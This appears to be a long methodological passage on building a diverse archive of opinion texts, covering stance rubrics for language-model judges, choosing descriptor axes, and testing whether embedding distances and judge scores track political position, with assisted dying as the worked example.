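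Counting refusals as midpoint scores can greatly distort the results. DeepSeek's model refused to take a position in 76% of its abortion answers. The positions it took averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.21 at the liberal end. Counting each refusal as a 5 would make the model look moderate. Timoneda had scored 700 answers from an earlier pilot by hand, using only the 0 to 10 scale. The judges later excluded 555 of these answers, mostly as refusals. Timoneda had given 347 of those 555 a 5 and 203 a 6.

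Even with a refusal label, some answers that aren't compromises can still score in the middle. Under Timoneda's rules, an answer takes a position if it says in its own voice that both sides have real merit, and it would naturally score 5, as the compromises do. A6 ends by saying that both sides have serious arguments, so it could easily be scored next to A5 again.

An archive works better when each score stands for a law and any answer that doesn't support one gets a separate label. The claim becomes "the law should allow a doctor to help an adult die at that adult's request", and the judge decides who would qualify.

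| Score | Who may get help to die under the law the answer supports | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | A3, A4 |
| 1 | Only people who are already dying | A5 |
| 2 | Anyone with a serious incurable illness, dying or not | |
| 3 | Any adult able to make the decision | A1, A2 |
| N | The answer discusses the question but supports no particular law | A6 |

The judge also needs rules for awkward cases:

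1. Score the law, not the author's confidence. "Probably legal for any adult" is a 3.
2. Look only at who qualifies. Waiting periods and second medical opinions don't change the score.
3. If the answer supports legalisation and mentions no restriction, give it a 3.
4. Count a view only if the answer endorses it. If the answer just reports other people's views, use N.
5. If the answer declines to discuss the question or is about something else, mark it as a refusal. The search discards it.
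6. Read the answer together with the question it responds to.
7. Copy out the words that decided the score, then give the score.

The first rule differs from Timoneda's, which moves a score towards 5 if hedging seriously weakens the commitment. That makes sense for measuring how firmly a system takes sides, but in an archive it would make an unsure supporter of legalisation for everyone look like a firm supporter of legalisation for some.

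Rule 3 is debatable, because a short answer may leave out restrictions that its author takes for granted. The alternative is a "not stated" label, which would probably apply to many short answers.

Rule 4 can also be reversed. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to count a tweet as supportive even if it only repeated someone else's support. This is sensible for tweets because people often repost what they agree with. Applied to A6, the same instruction would make the judge score a summary of the debate as an endorsement of whichever side it noticed.

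Rule 6 is worth stating, even though it seems obvious, because leaving it out caused scoring errors in Timoneda's study. When a scripted user demanded a straight answer about whether Nazism was evil, 85% of the replies had five words or fewer, and most were just "Yes". The judges saw the replies without the question, and in many cases one judge gave 5 and the other gave 0, although "Yes" was the strongest condemnation available. Timoneda had to correct these scores afterwards.

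The new scale also has fewer points than Timoneda's because Timoneda's rubric describes most scores in pairs, such as 6–7. That works for averages, but in an archive, a boundary between 6 and 7 would separate texts with no stated difference between them. Timoneda's rubric also gives 3 or 4 to an answer that presents legal abortion as an exception to the rule, and 5 to one that presents it as a compromise. Two answers could therefore support the same law and get different scores for how they describe it. On the assisted dying scale, "forbid it except for the dying" and "allow it only for the dying" both get a 1.

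Someone who prefers the plain for-against scale could keep it and add a second axis for the number of conditions. This would separate A5, which has one condition, from A6, which has none. It would also create many cells that no text can fill.

A second axis that records each answer's main ground is more useful, since A3 and A4 still share a cell. The judge could choose it from a list: autonomy, relief of suffering, pressure on vulnerable people, the value of life, the role of doctors, another ground, or none given. A3's main ground is autonomy and A4's is pressure on vulnerable people, so the archive can now keep both. Five scores and seven grounds make 35 cells, few enough that several texts can compete for most of them in a search of 500 evaluations.

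### Choosing the axes

Experts are one source for a list like this. A lawyer or a medical ethicist, for example, would quickly notice that the rubric omits whether the doctor gives the lethal drug or the patients take it themselves. But experts may divide a question more finely than the public does, or skip arguments they find weak.

Surveys provide wording that somebody has already worked on, and they show how common each answer is. Timoneda used surveys to set the neutral range on the abortion scale, and a report by the UN's climate panel to set the target for climate change. Those sources determined which answers should count as neutral or correct, but not what to measure. A survey also can't reveal an argument that its questions leave out.

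The best place to look for grounds is probably the arguments people actually make. Allaway and McKeown used software to extract 304 topics from position statements attached to comments. They also asked crowd workers to list related topics before seeing the extracted one, so that it wouldn't influence their lists. After cleaning, the dataset had 5,634 topics, typically with one example each. Many were near-duplicates, such as "prison privatization" and "privatization". Starting from real comments therefore produces plenty of candidates, and most of the work is merging them.

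A language model could also propose the axes. The QDAIF paper suggests giving a model like GPT-4 the task and the current axes and asking for a new one, but the experiment that follows used axes the researchers had picked themselves. They began searches with one story axis, either genre or ending, and added the other halfway through. These searches covered the two-axis grid much better than searches that kept a single axis, and nearly as well as searches that used both from the start. Replacing the ending axis with genre also helped, but replacing genre with ending made no notable difference. The experiment shows that a search can benefit from a good axis added late, but not that a model can find one.

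Better evidence on that comes from robotics. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026), GPT-4o proposed descriptors for a robot arm from a one-line description of the task. It suggested four moments, such as the first contact with a mug, and four things to measure, such as the gripper's position, which combine to give 16 descriptors. Each descriptor has its own grid, and every new movement competes for a place in every grid.

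They compared this with two other searches, one on a descriptor that an expert wrote and one on a descriptor that the model proposed directly. The table gives the average number of different solutions each search found, counted on the expert's axes.

| Task | Expert's descriptor | Model's direct proposal | Model's 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 6 | 141 | 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 | 97 | 334 |
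| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Push a mug | 110 | 138 | 141 |

The expert's search did surprisingly badly on the expert's own axes. Garrabé and colleagues explain that such axes capture meaningful differences but are slow to fill, which leaves the search with few successes to build on. They expect the expert's version to overtake the direct proposal in longer runs. The model also wrote the quality measures for its own searches, so the comparison doesn't test descriptors alone. No one tried giving the expert 16 descriptors.

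Two details look worth copying for texts. First, the researchers asked for all four suggestions at once, since separate requests tend to produce duplicates. One could likewise show a model a hundred real answers and ask for eight claims on which they disagree. Second, giving each axis its own grid would shrink the archive, because five scores and seven grounds would need only 12 cells instead of 35. But the search would then no longer look for particular combinations, such as an opponent who argues from autonomy.

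### What a reader can check

A named axis lets readers recognise when a text has been misplaced. Anyone can open the cell for "only people who are already dying", read the text, and use the rubric and the words the judge copied out to argue that it belongs elsewhere. Readers can't challenge a placement on a learned axis this way, because nobody specified what the axis should measure. Even with a rubric, the judge may not follow it, and small changes in the prompt may move the scores.

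Named axes also make empty cells informative. When the QDAIF researchers searched for stories ranging from poetic to formal, many cells at the poetic end stayed empty. They could see which kind of story was missing and suggest that this happened because their starting examples weren't very poetic. Similarly, if an archive of opinions had nothing at score 2, someone would have reason to check the starting texts before concluding that nobody holds that view.

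A name can also be used in a prompt for new texts, unlike coordinates such as 1.3 and −0.4 in a learned latent space. In the poetry experiment, the researchers first asked GPT-4 simply to vary the genre and tone, and some cells, including ones for limericks, stayed empty. They then named a target genre and tone in each request.

### What a name leaves out

The search looks for variety only on the axes it is given. In one QDAIF run, which generated stories about a spy and a politician, the axis ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. The search filled all 20 bins and reached a QD score of 19.6 out of a possible 20. Yet many of the stories followed the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which a writer given this subject would care about. Some left out the other character, even though the quality question asked for both. Neither the coverage nor the QD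 score reflected these problems.

An assisted dying archive with only the legal scale could go wrong in the same way, filling every cell with answers about pain in hospitals and none about disability or religion. The grounds axis would help, but every answer might still take the doctor's point of view. An axis for five points of view would raise the number of cells from 35 to 175, so only a few axes can be added this way. It is more practical to stop the search halfway, have someone compare the archive with real answers, and add an axis only for the most serious gap.

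Naming an axis can also frame a question in terms that some people reject. Timoneda's rubric for Catalan independence gives a 3 or 4, on the unionist side of the middle, to answers that simply defer to the constitution. This is defensible because the Spanish constitution favors that side, but a person who cares mainly about legal procedure might well call those answers neutral. The assisted dying scale has a similar bias. It ranks laws by how many people may get help to die, which suits those who see the matter as one of personal freedom. A disabled opponent might say that the real issue is whether people can get decent care, and the scale would record only a 0. Many opponents also refuse to use the term "assisted dying".

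People don't reliably object when the framing is wrong. Allaway and McKeown let crowd workers correct a topic that didn't fit the comment, but the workers made corrections only 30% of the time and tended to choose a stance even when the topic made little sense. A language model judge told to return a score may be at least as likely to accept a bad framing. The rubric should therefore include a label for answers that reject the question's terms, and people from each side should read the wording before the search starts. If the judge uses that label often, the claim needs rewriting.

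## Testing whether embedding distance follows difference in position

A reader can check a stance score against its rubric, but an embedding distance has no rubric. The only way to test whether embedding distance follows difference in position is to measure it between texts whose positions are already clear.

### The triplet test

The test from the first section compares a text $a_i$ with a paraphrase $m_i$ and a closely worded reversal $n_i$, as with A1, A2 and A3. Over $N$ such triplets, the score is the share in which the paraphrase lies closer than the reversal:

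$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[d(a_i, m_i) < d(a_i, n_i)\bigr].$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a whole embedding, $d$ can be 1 minus the cosine similarity. For a finished axis, it is the gap between two coordinates. Both are worth testing, because reducing an embedding to a few axes can lose a difference that the embedding contained.

Random distances would score about 50%. Distances based only on wording would score close to 0 on triplets like this one, because A1 shares 15 of its 17 words with A3 but only "to" and "how" with A2. But if the paraphrases reuse most of the original words, wording alone can produce a good score. A value of $T$ therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the triplets were.

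Someone could build a test set for assisted dying like this:

1. Collect about a hundred real answers from all sides, including conditional ones.
2. Have a language model restate each answer in new words, keeping the law it supports, the conditions and the main ground.
3. Have the model reverse the position of each answer while changing as few words as possible.
4. Read every triplet and discard those where the paraphrase has drifted or the reversal makes no sense.
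5. Compute $T$ for each side separately as well as overall.

Step 3 is difficult. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, needed reversed arguments as training data. They worried that plain negation would produce false statements, which an embedding model might recognise by their falsehood instead of their stance. They therefore told a language model to accept the facts in an argument but deny that they justify the conclusion. Applied to A4, this might give "The law should not forbid assisted dying just because old, ill and disabled people would feel pressure to stop being a burden." The reversed arguments and the originals had 59% of their distinct words in common, compared with 9% for ordinary pairs of opposed arguments.

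A hundred triplets give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 75%, the measured rate will usually fall between 66% and 84%. That's precise enough to reject a bad embedding model, but not to choose between two similar ones.

For positions, the stronger form of the test needs an $n$ that keeps the stance but changes the ground or the conditions. For A1, $n$ could be "Assisted dying should be legal, because people have a right to be spared a painful death."

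### Why the axis of greatest variance can miss stance

Suppose that the embeddings of a set of answers vary in only two ways. Style varies along a direction $u$ with variance 4. Stance varies along a direction $v$, at right angles to $u$, with variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Any possible axis in this space makes some angle $\theta$ with $u$, and the variance of the texts along it is

$$4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1 + 3\cos^2\theta.$$

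This is largest when $\theta = 0$, so the first principal component is style. It accounts for 80% of the total variance and has zero correlation with stance, so a text could change sides without moving along it.

Distance in the full space does little better. Suppose the stance coordinate is −1 for opponents and +1 for supporters, so its variance is 1 if the sides are equally large. Reversing a text's stance while keeping its style moves it a squared distance of $2^2 = 4$. A paraphrase in a new, randomly drawn style lies at an average squared distance of $2 \times 4 = 8$ from the original, twice the style variance of 4. If style is normally distributed, $T$ is 52%, hardly better than chance, even though one direction in the space separates the two sides perfectly.

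In real collections, style and stance are usually correlated to some degree. If the correlation is 0.5 and the variances are unchanged, the first component holds 86% of the variance, and its correlation with stance is 0.60. Someone who checked only the component's correlation with stance might call it a stance axis. But switching a text's side while keeping its style would move the text along this axis by only about a quarter of the axis's standard deviation.

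To find out what an axis mostly measures, one can record each text's length, style, subtopic and stance, then use regression to predict its coordinate $z$ from them. The share of variance that the prediction $\hat{z}$ explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat{z})^2}{\sum (z - \bar{z})^2},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average coordinate. For assisted dying, length could be the word count, style could be a formality score plus a label for personal or institutional writing, subtopic could be the main ground, and stance could be the score on the four-point legal scale. Answers like A6 should have a separate category, not a value in the middle. The stance labels have to come from people, or from a judge that people have already checked.

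Each attribute needs both the $R^2$ from a regression on that attribute alone and the drop in $R^2$ when it is left out of a regression on all the attributes. In the correlated example, stance alone explains 36% of the variance in the first component. Style alone explains 98.5%, so adding stance to style contributes only 1.5 percentage points.

In the same calculation, suppose a language model restates every answer in one plain sentence, and this cuts the variance of style from 4 to 0.5. If stance and style are still uncorrelated, stance becomes the first component and accounts for 67% of the variance. This is probably the best argument for extracting opinions before embedding them.

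### Evidence from political texts

Political scientists have been testing for much longer whether the main dimension in a body of text is ideology. The best-known method is Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts* (2008). It predates modern embeddings and uses only word counts. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of times word $j$ appears in text $i$, the model is

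$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\,\omega_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ adjusts for the text's length and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is. The text's position is $\omega_i$, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly use of the word changes with position. The meaning of $\omega$ isn't specified in advance, so it is whichever single dimension best accounts for the word counts after adjusting for length and word frequency.

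Slapin and Proksch applied this to German party manifestos and got a plausible left–right ordering. But manifestos are unusually suitable because they are long, share a format, and address much the same issues for the same elections.

Political positions are harder to measure from parliamentary speeches. Lauderdale and Herzog, in *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Speech* (2016), argue that existing methods perform poorly unless the texts discuss the same issues in the same style. They therefore scaled each debate separately and then combined the results. Even so, the main dimension in the Irish parliament separated government from opposition, not left from right. This is a real political difference, but a researcher who assumed that the first dimension was ideology would have misread it.

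Rheault and Cochrane had more success with embeddings. In *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora* (2020), they trained a vector for each party on British, Canadian and American speeches, then reduced the vectors' dimensions with principal component analysis. The placements matched expert surveys and other measures of ideology reasonably well. But the training data included each speaker's party, and each party vector summarises many speeches, so the quirks of single speeches largely average out. A search that places one essay at a time doesn't have that advantage.

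An archive of answers to one question automatically meets Lauderdale and Herzog's condition about issues, but it meets the one about style only if someone first makes the answers uniform in style.

### What happens with negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a triplet test on ordinary sentences. The paraphrases came from pairs that human annotators had rated at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and a simple program made the reversals by adding or removing a negation. The paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the reversal was in 77% of cases, averaged over eight recent embedding models, and in 71% for all-mpnet-base-v2, the older model that Guo and colleagues used in their text search.

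One of Cao's examples pairs "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which annotators rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. For bge-base-en-v1.5, the first sentence's similarity was 0.88 with the paraphrase and 0.96 with the negation.

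The paraphrases in this dataset are probably easier than A2, because they tend to reuse words such as "polar bear" and "obesity". For pairs that annotators rated from 0.6 to 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent with an important difference, Cao found that the negation was closer in 52% of cases. For pairs rated below 0.2, it was closer in 99%. Embedding distance evidently depends much more on shared topic and sentence structure than on agreement.

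SemAntoNeg is a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms. A model has to pick the one true paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. The eight recent models averaged 59%, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%. A larger model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%, so the choice of embedding model can matter a great deal. But SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, scored 59%, so size doesn't guarantee a good result.

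Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to a contested question in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They used all-mpnet-base-v2 to measure how similar three sentences were to "Global warming is real", before and after training the model further on negated and hedged sentences.

| View of global warming in the sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: it is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
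| Doubt: the evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Firm agreement: it is certainly happening | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before the extra training, the denial was the closest of the three sentences and the doubtful one was the furthest, although its view lies between those of the other two. After the training, the three were in the right order.

Negation is still simpler than stance. A4 opposes assisted dying without using the word "not", and most real opponents wouldn't write their essays by adding negations to a supporter's essay.

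### What happens with argued opinions

Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, tested embeddings on arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users attach arguments for and against a claim. They collected 5,631 discussions with about 430,000 arguments, then compared pairs of agreeing arguments with pairs of opposing ones.

With all-mpnet-base-v2, the two groups had nearly the same distribution of cosine similarities. Ghafouri and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and got 0.004. So the similarity of two arguments gave almost no information about whether they were on the same side. NV-Embed-v1, a far larger model that led a standard ranking at the time, had the same problem.

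Real pairs like these are more representative of what a search will encounter than deliberately difficult triplets. The failure also looks different on these pairs, since stance has almost no effect on the embedding distances and opponents aren't consistently closer together than allies.

Sparacino and colleagues made the test easier by stating the wanted stance in the query. Each query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. They retrieved as many results as the claim had arguments of the requested stance, then counted how many had the right topic but the wrong stance. For an untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent model with eight billion parameters, this was 39.7% of results. The data held nearly equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments, so a model that always found the topic but ignored the stance would have got about 50% wrong. The untuned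 model therefore used the instruction a little.

They also deleted the stance word from each query and measured how much the similarities changed. For arguments of the wrong stance, the average change was only 0.036, even though whether a result is right depends on that word.

Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together, reduced the stance error only from 39.7% to 38.5%. The reranker was an off-the-shelf model from the same family.

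Research on mathematical reasoning has found a similar gap. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diversity measures can detect when two correct solutions take different approaches. Human annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions as using the same approach or different ones, and two independent annotators agreed on 80% of them. The researchers then reworded some solutions without changing the approach. Even light rewording pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

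To cover more solutions, they used a language model judge that had matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. They compared three distance measures on individual pairs, and embedding cosine was the weakest for all three models' solutions. For two of the three models, the best measure was a count of shared two-word sequences. On whole sets, existing measures usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. If the same holds for opinions, embedding distance would show when an archive goes from one view to two, but would be of little use for detecting further views.

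Both kinds of distance also did worse on problems where the solutions shared more words, because restated conditions and standard steps hid the part that differed. Answers about assisted dying also share a lot of material, such as definitions, descriptions of current law and remarks about how difficult the subject is.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure variety without using distance. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions from the viewpoints of several roles, such as people from different countries. They used embedding similarity to help choose contrasting roles, but measured the variety of opinions by counting the different answer options a model's reasoning reached.

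They also scored the text on eight features of vocabulary and sentence structure, and this score sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the number of distinct opinions. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy, the text score rose for all four models on all three training datasets. The reported number of distinct opinions fell on all three, for example from 1.91 to 1.73 on questions from global opinion surveys. When the researchers also rewarded textual diversity, both measures were higher than before the reinforcement learning. More varied text can therefore come with either more or fewer opinions. Counting options works only if somebody has listed them first, which makes the method similar to using a named axis.

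### Training an embedding to follow stance

These failures come largely from how developers train embedding models, so more training can reduce them. The usual method, contrastive training, moves a text's vector closer to examples that should count as similar and further from examples that should count as different. Opposing arguments on the same topic can serve as the different examples.

Sparacino and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the stance error on new claims fell from 39.7% to 2%. The tuned model had become more sensitive to the instruction, and deleting the stance word now changed the similarity to wrong-stance arguments by 0.238. However, it had also become less sensitive to the claim. On another set of arguments, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

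They suspected the training data because every example to avoid was an opposing argument on the right topic, so a model could do well without paying much attention to topic. They tried a balanced mixture in which a third of these examples had only the wrong stance, a third had only the wrong topic, and a third had both wrong. Off-topic results fell to 11.8%, and to 11.0% when half of the opposing arguments were the reversed kind described earlier, so the change only partly fixed the problem.

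The effect also depended on the model. On a larger evaluation set, 31.4% of results from Instructor-XL, an older model, had the wrong stance after training on the balanced mixture, compared with 17.5% after the first kind of training. On a medical set of 14 claims about brain tumours, off-topic results from the Qwen model rose from 12% to 32% after the first kind of training. Fewer of its results were correct than before any tuning, whereas slightly more were correct after training on the balanced mixture.

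Off-topic retrieval could be a problem even in an archive where every text answers the same question. The topics in these experiments were particular claims, and the nearest equivalent within one debate is the reason an argument gives for its position. A model that has become less sensitive to topics may place an argument about disabled people close to one about religious duty because both oppose legalisation.

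The Kialo training data has a version of this problem because Ghafouri and colleagues treated two arguments against the same claim as agreeing, whatever their reasons. A model trained this way should place A3 and A4 close together. This is fine for a stance axis but makes the model less suitable for an axis meant to separate positions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much the training worsened the model's scores for general similarity, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Before training, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings. They compared LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, with training all the weights.

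| Training | Separation of agreeing and opposing pairs | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| LoRA | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| All weights | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The two training rows otherwise use the same settings. LoRA loses little general similarity and gains much of the separation, so it is the sensible default. The test discussions were separate from the training discussions, so the separation doesn't come from memorizing which side an argument belonged to.

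As a demonstration, they searched tweets by members of the US Congress for ones similar to "Abortion is healthcare." The original model returned 129 tweets above a fixed similarity threshold, 76% of them from Democrats. The LoRA version returned 47, 91% of them from Democrats. For "Abortion is murder", the share from Republicans rose from 67% to 80%, but the LoRA version returned only 15 tweets. A politician's party is also only a rough guide to the stance of a particular tweet.

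Truong and colleagues' additional training raised the average score on four negation benchmarks from 32 to 54. The average on 56 general tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the clustering score within it fell from 43.7 to 36.9, a loss that matters more for learned axes. The original model is therefore probably better for grouping answers by subtopic.

In their training data, a sentence with "probably" added counted as similar to the original, and a negated sentence counted as different. This would be useful for assisted dying, since the rubric in the previous section also ignores how confident an author sounds. But the data doesn't cover conditions, so someone would have to add examples in which "only for people who are already dying" counts as a difference.

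### What a labelled projection can recover

The embedding model doesn't always need retraining. In the example with style and stance, distances were nearly useless because stance had less variance than style, but the direction $v$ still separated the two sides perfectly. A set of labelled texts can be enough to find such a direction.

Subtracting the opponents' average vector from the supporters' average vector gives a stance axis if style and stance are uncorrelated. With the correlation of 0.5, the averages differ by 2 units of style and 2 units of stance, so the resulting axis mixes the two equally.

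Linear regression removes the mixture. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors, and let $c$ list each coordinate's covariance with stance. The regression weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight on style is 0 and the weight on stance is 1, so projecting the texts onto $w$ gives a pure stance axis. Pairing texts that differ mainly in which side they take also cancels unwanted differences. The partisanship method from the first section does this with clusters of posts.

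Real embeddings are harder to work with because a regression on 768 dimensions can usually fit any labels on 200 texts perfectly, even random ones. A penalty on large weights helps, but the direction still has to be tested on texts that weren't used to fit it. The triplet test is a good choice here because a direction can't pass it by picking up style that correlates with position.

Cao tried a simpler correction that keeps the original dimensions and changes how much each counts. For dimension $k$, let $\bar{v}^k$ be its average contribution to making the paraphrase more similar than the negation, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The weight is

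$$w^k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}^k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar{v}^j}},$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour useful dimensions. With 200 labelled examples from SemAntoNeg, the average accuracy of the eight recent models on the rest of the benchmark rose from 59% to 74%. Going to 1,000 examples added only about 1.5 points more. The original vectors therefore contained a good deal of information that ordinary cosine similarity didn't use. But all-mpnet-base-v2 rose only from 32% to 45%, so a weak model remains weak.

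A regression can combine dimensions, which Cao's method can't, so a full projection might recover more. These results also concern negation, so they don't show how much argued stance a fixed embedding contains. Ghafouri and colleagues' near-zero separation doesn't show this either, because they measured distances and didn't try to find a direction in the embedding space that tracks stance.

The projection would suit a search because it needs few labels and little computation. People or a checked judge could label a few hundred answers once, and the projection would then place thousands of new ones with one embedding and one multiplication each. Any mistakes in the labels would carry over to the axis. The axis might also stop working when the search produces kinds of answer that the labelled set lacked.

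A stance direction fitted to answers about one question is also unlikely to carry over well to another. One fitted to answers about assisted dying would probably need new labels for answers about gun control. When Cao learned the weights from simple negations and applied them to the harder benchmark, the recent models gained 2.4 points on average, compared with 14.5 when the 200 examples came from the benchmark itself.

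## Testing whether judge scores follow difference in position

A judge's mistakes carry over to a projection fitted to its labels and to an archive that uses the judge to place every text. Testing a judge means comparing its scores with a reference that doesn't come from a language model, and the choice of reference limits what the test can show.

### What a judge can be checked against

| Reference | What a close match shows | What it leaves open |
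|---|---|---|
| Stance labels that people give to single texts | The judge reads texts much as those people do | Whether people with other politics would choose the same labels |
| Expert ratings of a party or author | Average scores follow the author's reputation | Whether any one text is in the right place |
| Roll-call votes | What politicians write predicts how they vote | What the texts support, where party tactics shape the votes |
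| Survey answers from the same authors | The scores match the views that authors report elsewhere | Whether the judge can place a text that hides its author's view |
| Readers' own agreement with each text | Texts placed together appeal to the same people | Why they appeal |

A language model has no voting record or party, so labels and readers' agreement are the only references left for model-written answers. Voting records and party still matter because much of the evidence about judges comes from studies of politicians.

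A label from one person can be a weak reference. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, had 597 people rate 899 tweets by members of the US Congress from extremely left to extremely right, without telling them who wrote each tweet. Each tweet got about 16 usable ratings, and the average rating had a reliability of 0.92, meaning that averages from two such groups should correlate at about that level. If $R_n$ is the reliability of an average of $n$ ratings, the reliability of a single rating is

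$$R_1 = \frac{R_n}{n - (n-1)R_n},$$

which comes to only 0.42 here. The raters had no definition of left or right to work from, and a written rubric should help a good deal.

A close match between text-based scores and votes can hide errors in both. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) used a language model classifier to find the stances in tweets and newsletters by 433 members of Congress, then combined them into one score per member. These scores correlated at 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard left–right scores that political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. But both methods put the "Squad", a small group of very progressive House Democrats, closer to the centre than most observers would. DW-NOMINATE does this because members of the group sometimes vote against bills they consider not progressive enough, which looks the same as siding with Republicans. The text scores do it because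 members of the group often criticise Democratic leaders, which the scale counted as conservative.

Expert ratings have a different weakness, because they can reflect knowledge from outside the text. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) compared model scores for 235 party manifestos with expert ratings of the same parties. The two matched much less closely on decentralisation than on the other five issues. Experts had spread the parties over the whole scale, although almost no manifesto opposes decentralisation. An older project, in which people labelled the manifestos sentence by sentence, also recorded hardly any opposition. The experts probably knew things about the parties that the manifestos leave out, so the models may have described the texts more accurately than the expert ratings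 did.

### Accuracy on model-written answers

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested judges on the kind of text an archive would hold. Two of the researchers labelled 500 model-written responses on political issues as only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or a refusal. They disagreed on 14, and a third researcher settled those. Thirteen language models then labelled the same responses under eight prompts.

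The best result was a macro F1 of 0.77, from Llama-3.1-70B. For any one label $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were correct, and recall $R_c$ is the share of texts with that true label that the judge found. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the result over all $C$ labels:

$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} F_c.$$

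Macro F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers support assisted dying, 10 oppose it and 10 take no side. A judge that labels every answer "for" is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.30, because its F1 is 0.89 on "for" and 0 on the other two labels.

Most of Llama's errors were mix-ups between the "only" and "mostly" labels. When Röttger and colleagues merged those labels, macro F1 rose to 0.88. A text counts as "mostly" rather than "only" if it mentions the other side, so an essay that supports legalisation throughout but mentions one risk at the end is mostly pro. An archive can merge these labels with little loss, since they differ in how one-sided a text is, not in which law it supports.

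The model almost never confused pro texts with con texts, so the errors that remain after merging must mostly involve the neutral and refusal labels. In an assisted dying archive, such errors would fall between A6, which takes no side, and a cautious answer like A5.

The figure of 0.77 is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 104 combinations of model and prompt by their scores on the same 500 texts. The prompt also mattered a lot. Llama-3.1-70B scored as low as 0.62 with one of the other prompts, and a much smaller Llama model never scored above 0.44. The winning prompt, as printed in the paper, mistakenly describes a mostly con text as a core example of label 2, which stands for mostly pro. The model evidently relied on the rest of the definition, but the error is a good reason to proofread a rubric.

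Even rare confusions of pro and con can cause problems when one side has few texts. Suppose a search produces 950 supporters and 50 opponents, and the judge puts 2% of each on the wrong side. The "against" cell then receives 49 real opponents and 19 supporters, so 28% of its texts are misplaced. The search keeps only the best text in each cell, and if the model writes better essays in favour than against, that text may well be a misplaced supporter. Someone checking a judge for this purpose should look at the precision of each label, especially the rare ones, before any average.

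Those judges date from 2024. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, used three much newer ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, to score answers by GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 on six contested topics. The scale again had five points, and the majority label counted. Chalkidis measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

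where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled their scores among the texts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

Alpha was 0.91 for answers to prompts built from templates and 0.82 for answers to more natural prompts that a language model wrote. Agreement was lowest on the war between Russia and Ukraine, at 0.60 and 0.72. Chalkidis suggests that the natural prompts drew more hedged answers, which are harder to place. Those answers also clustered more tightly around neutral, which makes $D_e$ smaller and may have lowered alpha even if the judges differed no more than on the template prompts.

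Chalkidis compared the judges only with each other, so they could have a high alpha and still agree on the wrong label. Newer judges probably do better than 0.77 on the IssueBench responses, but we can't confirm that from these figures.

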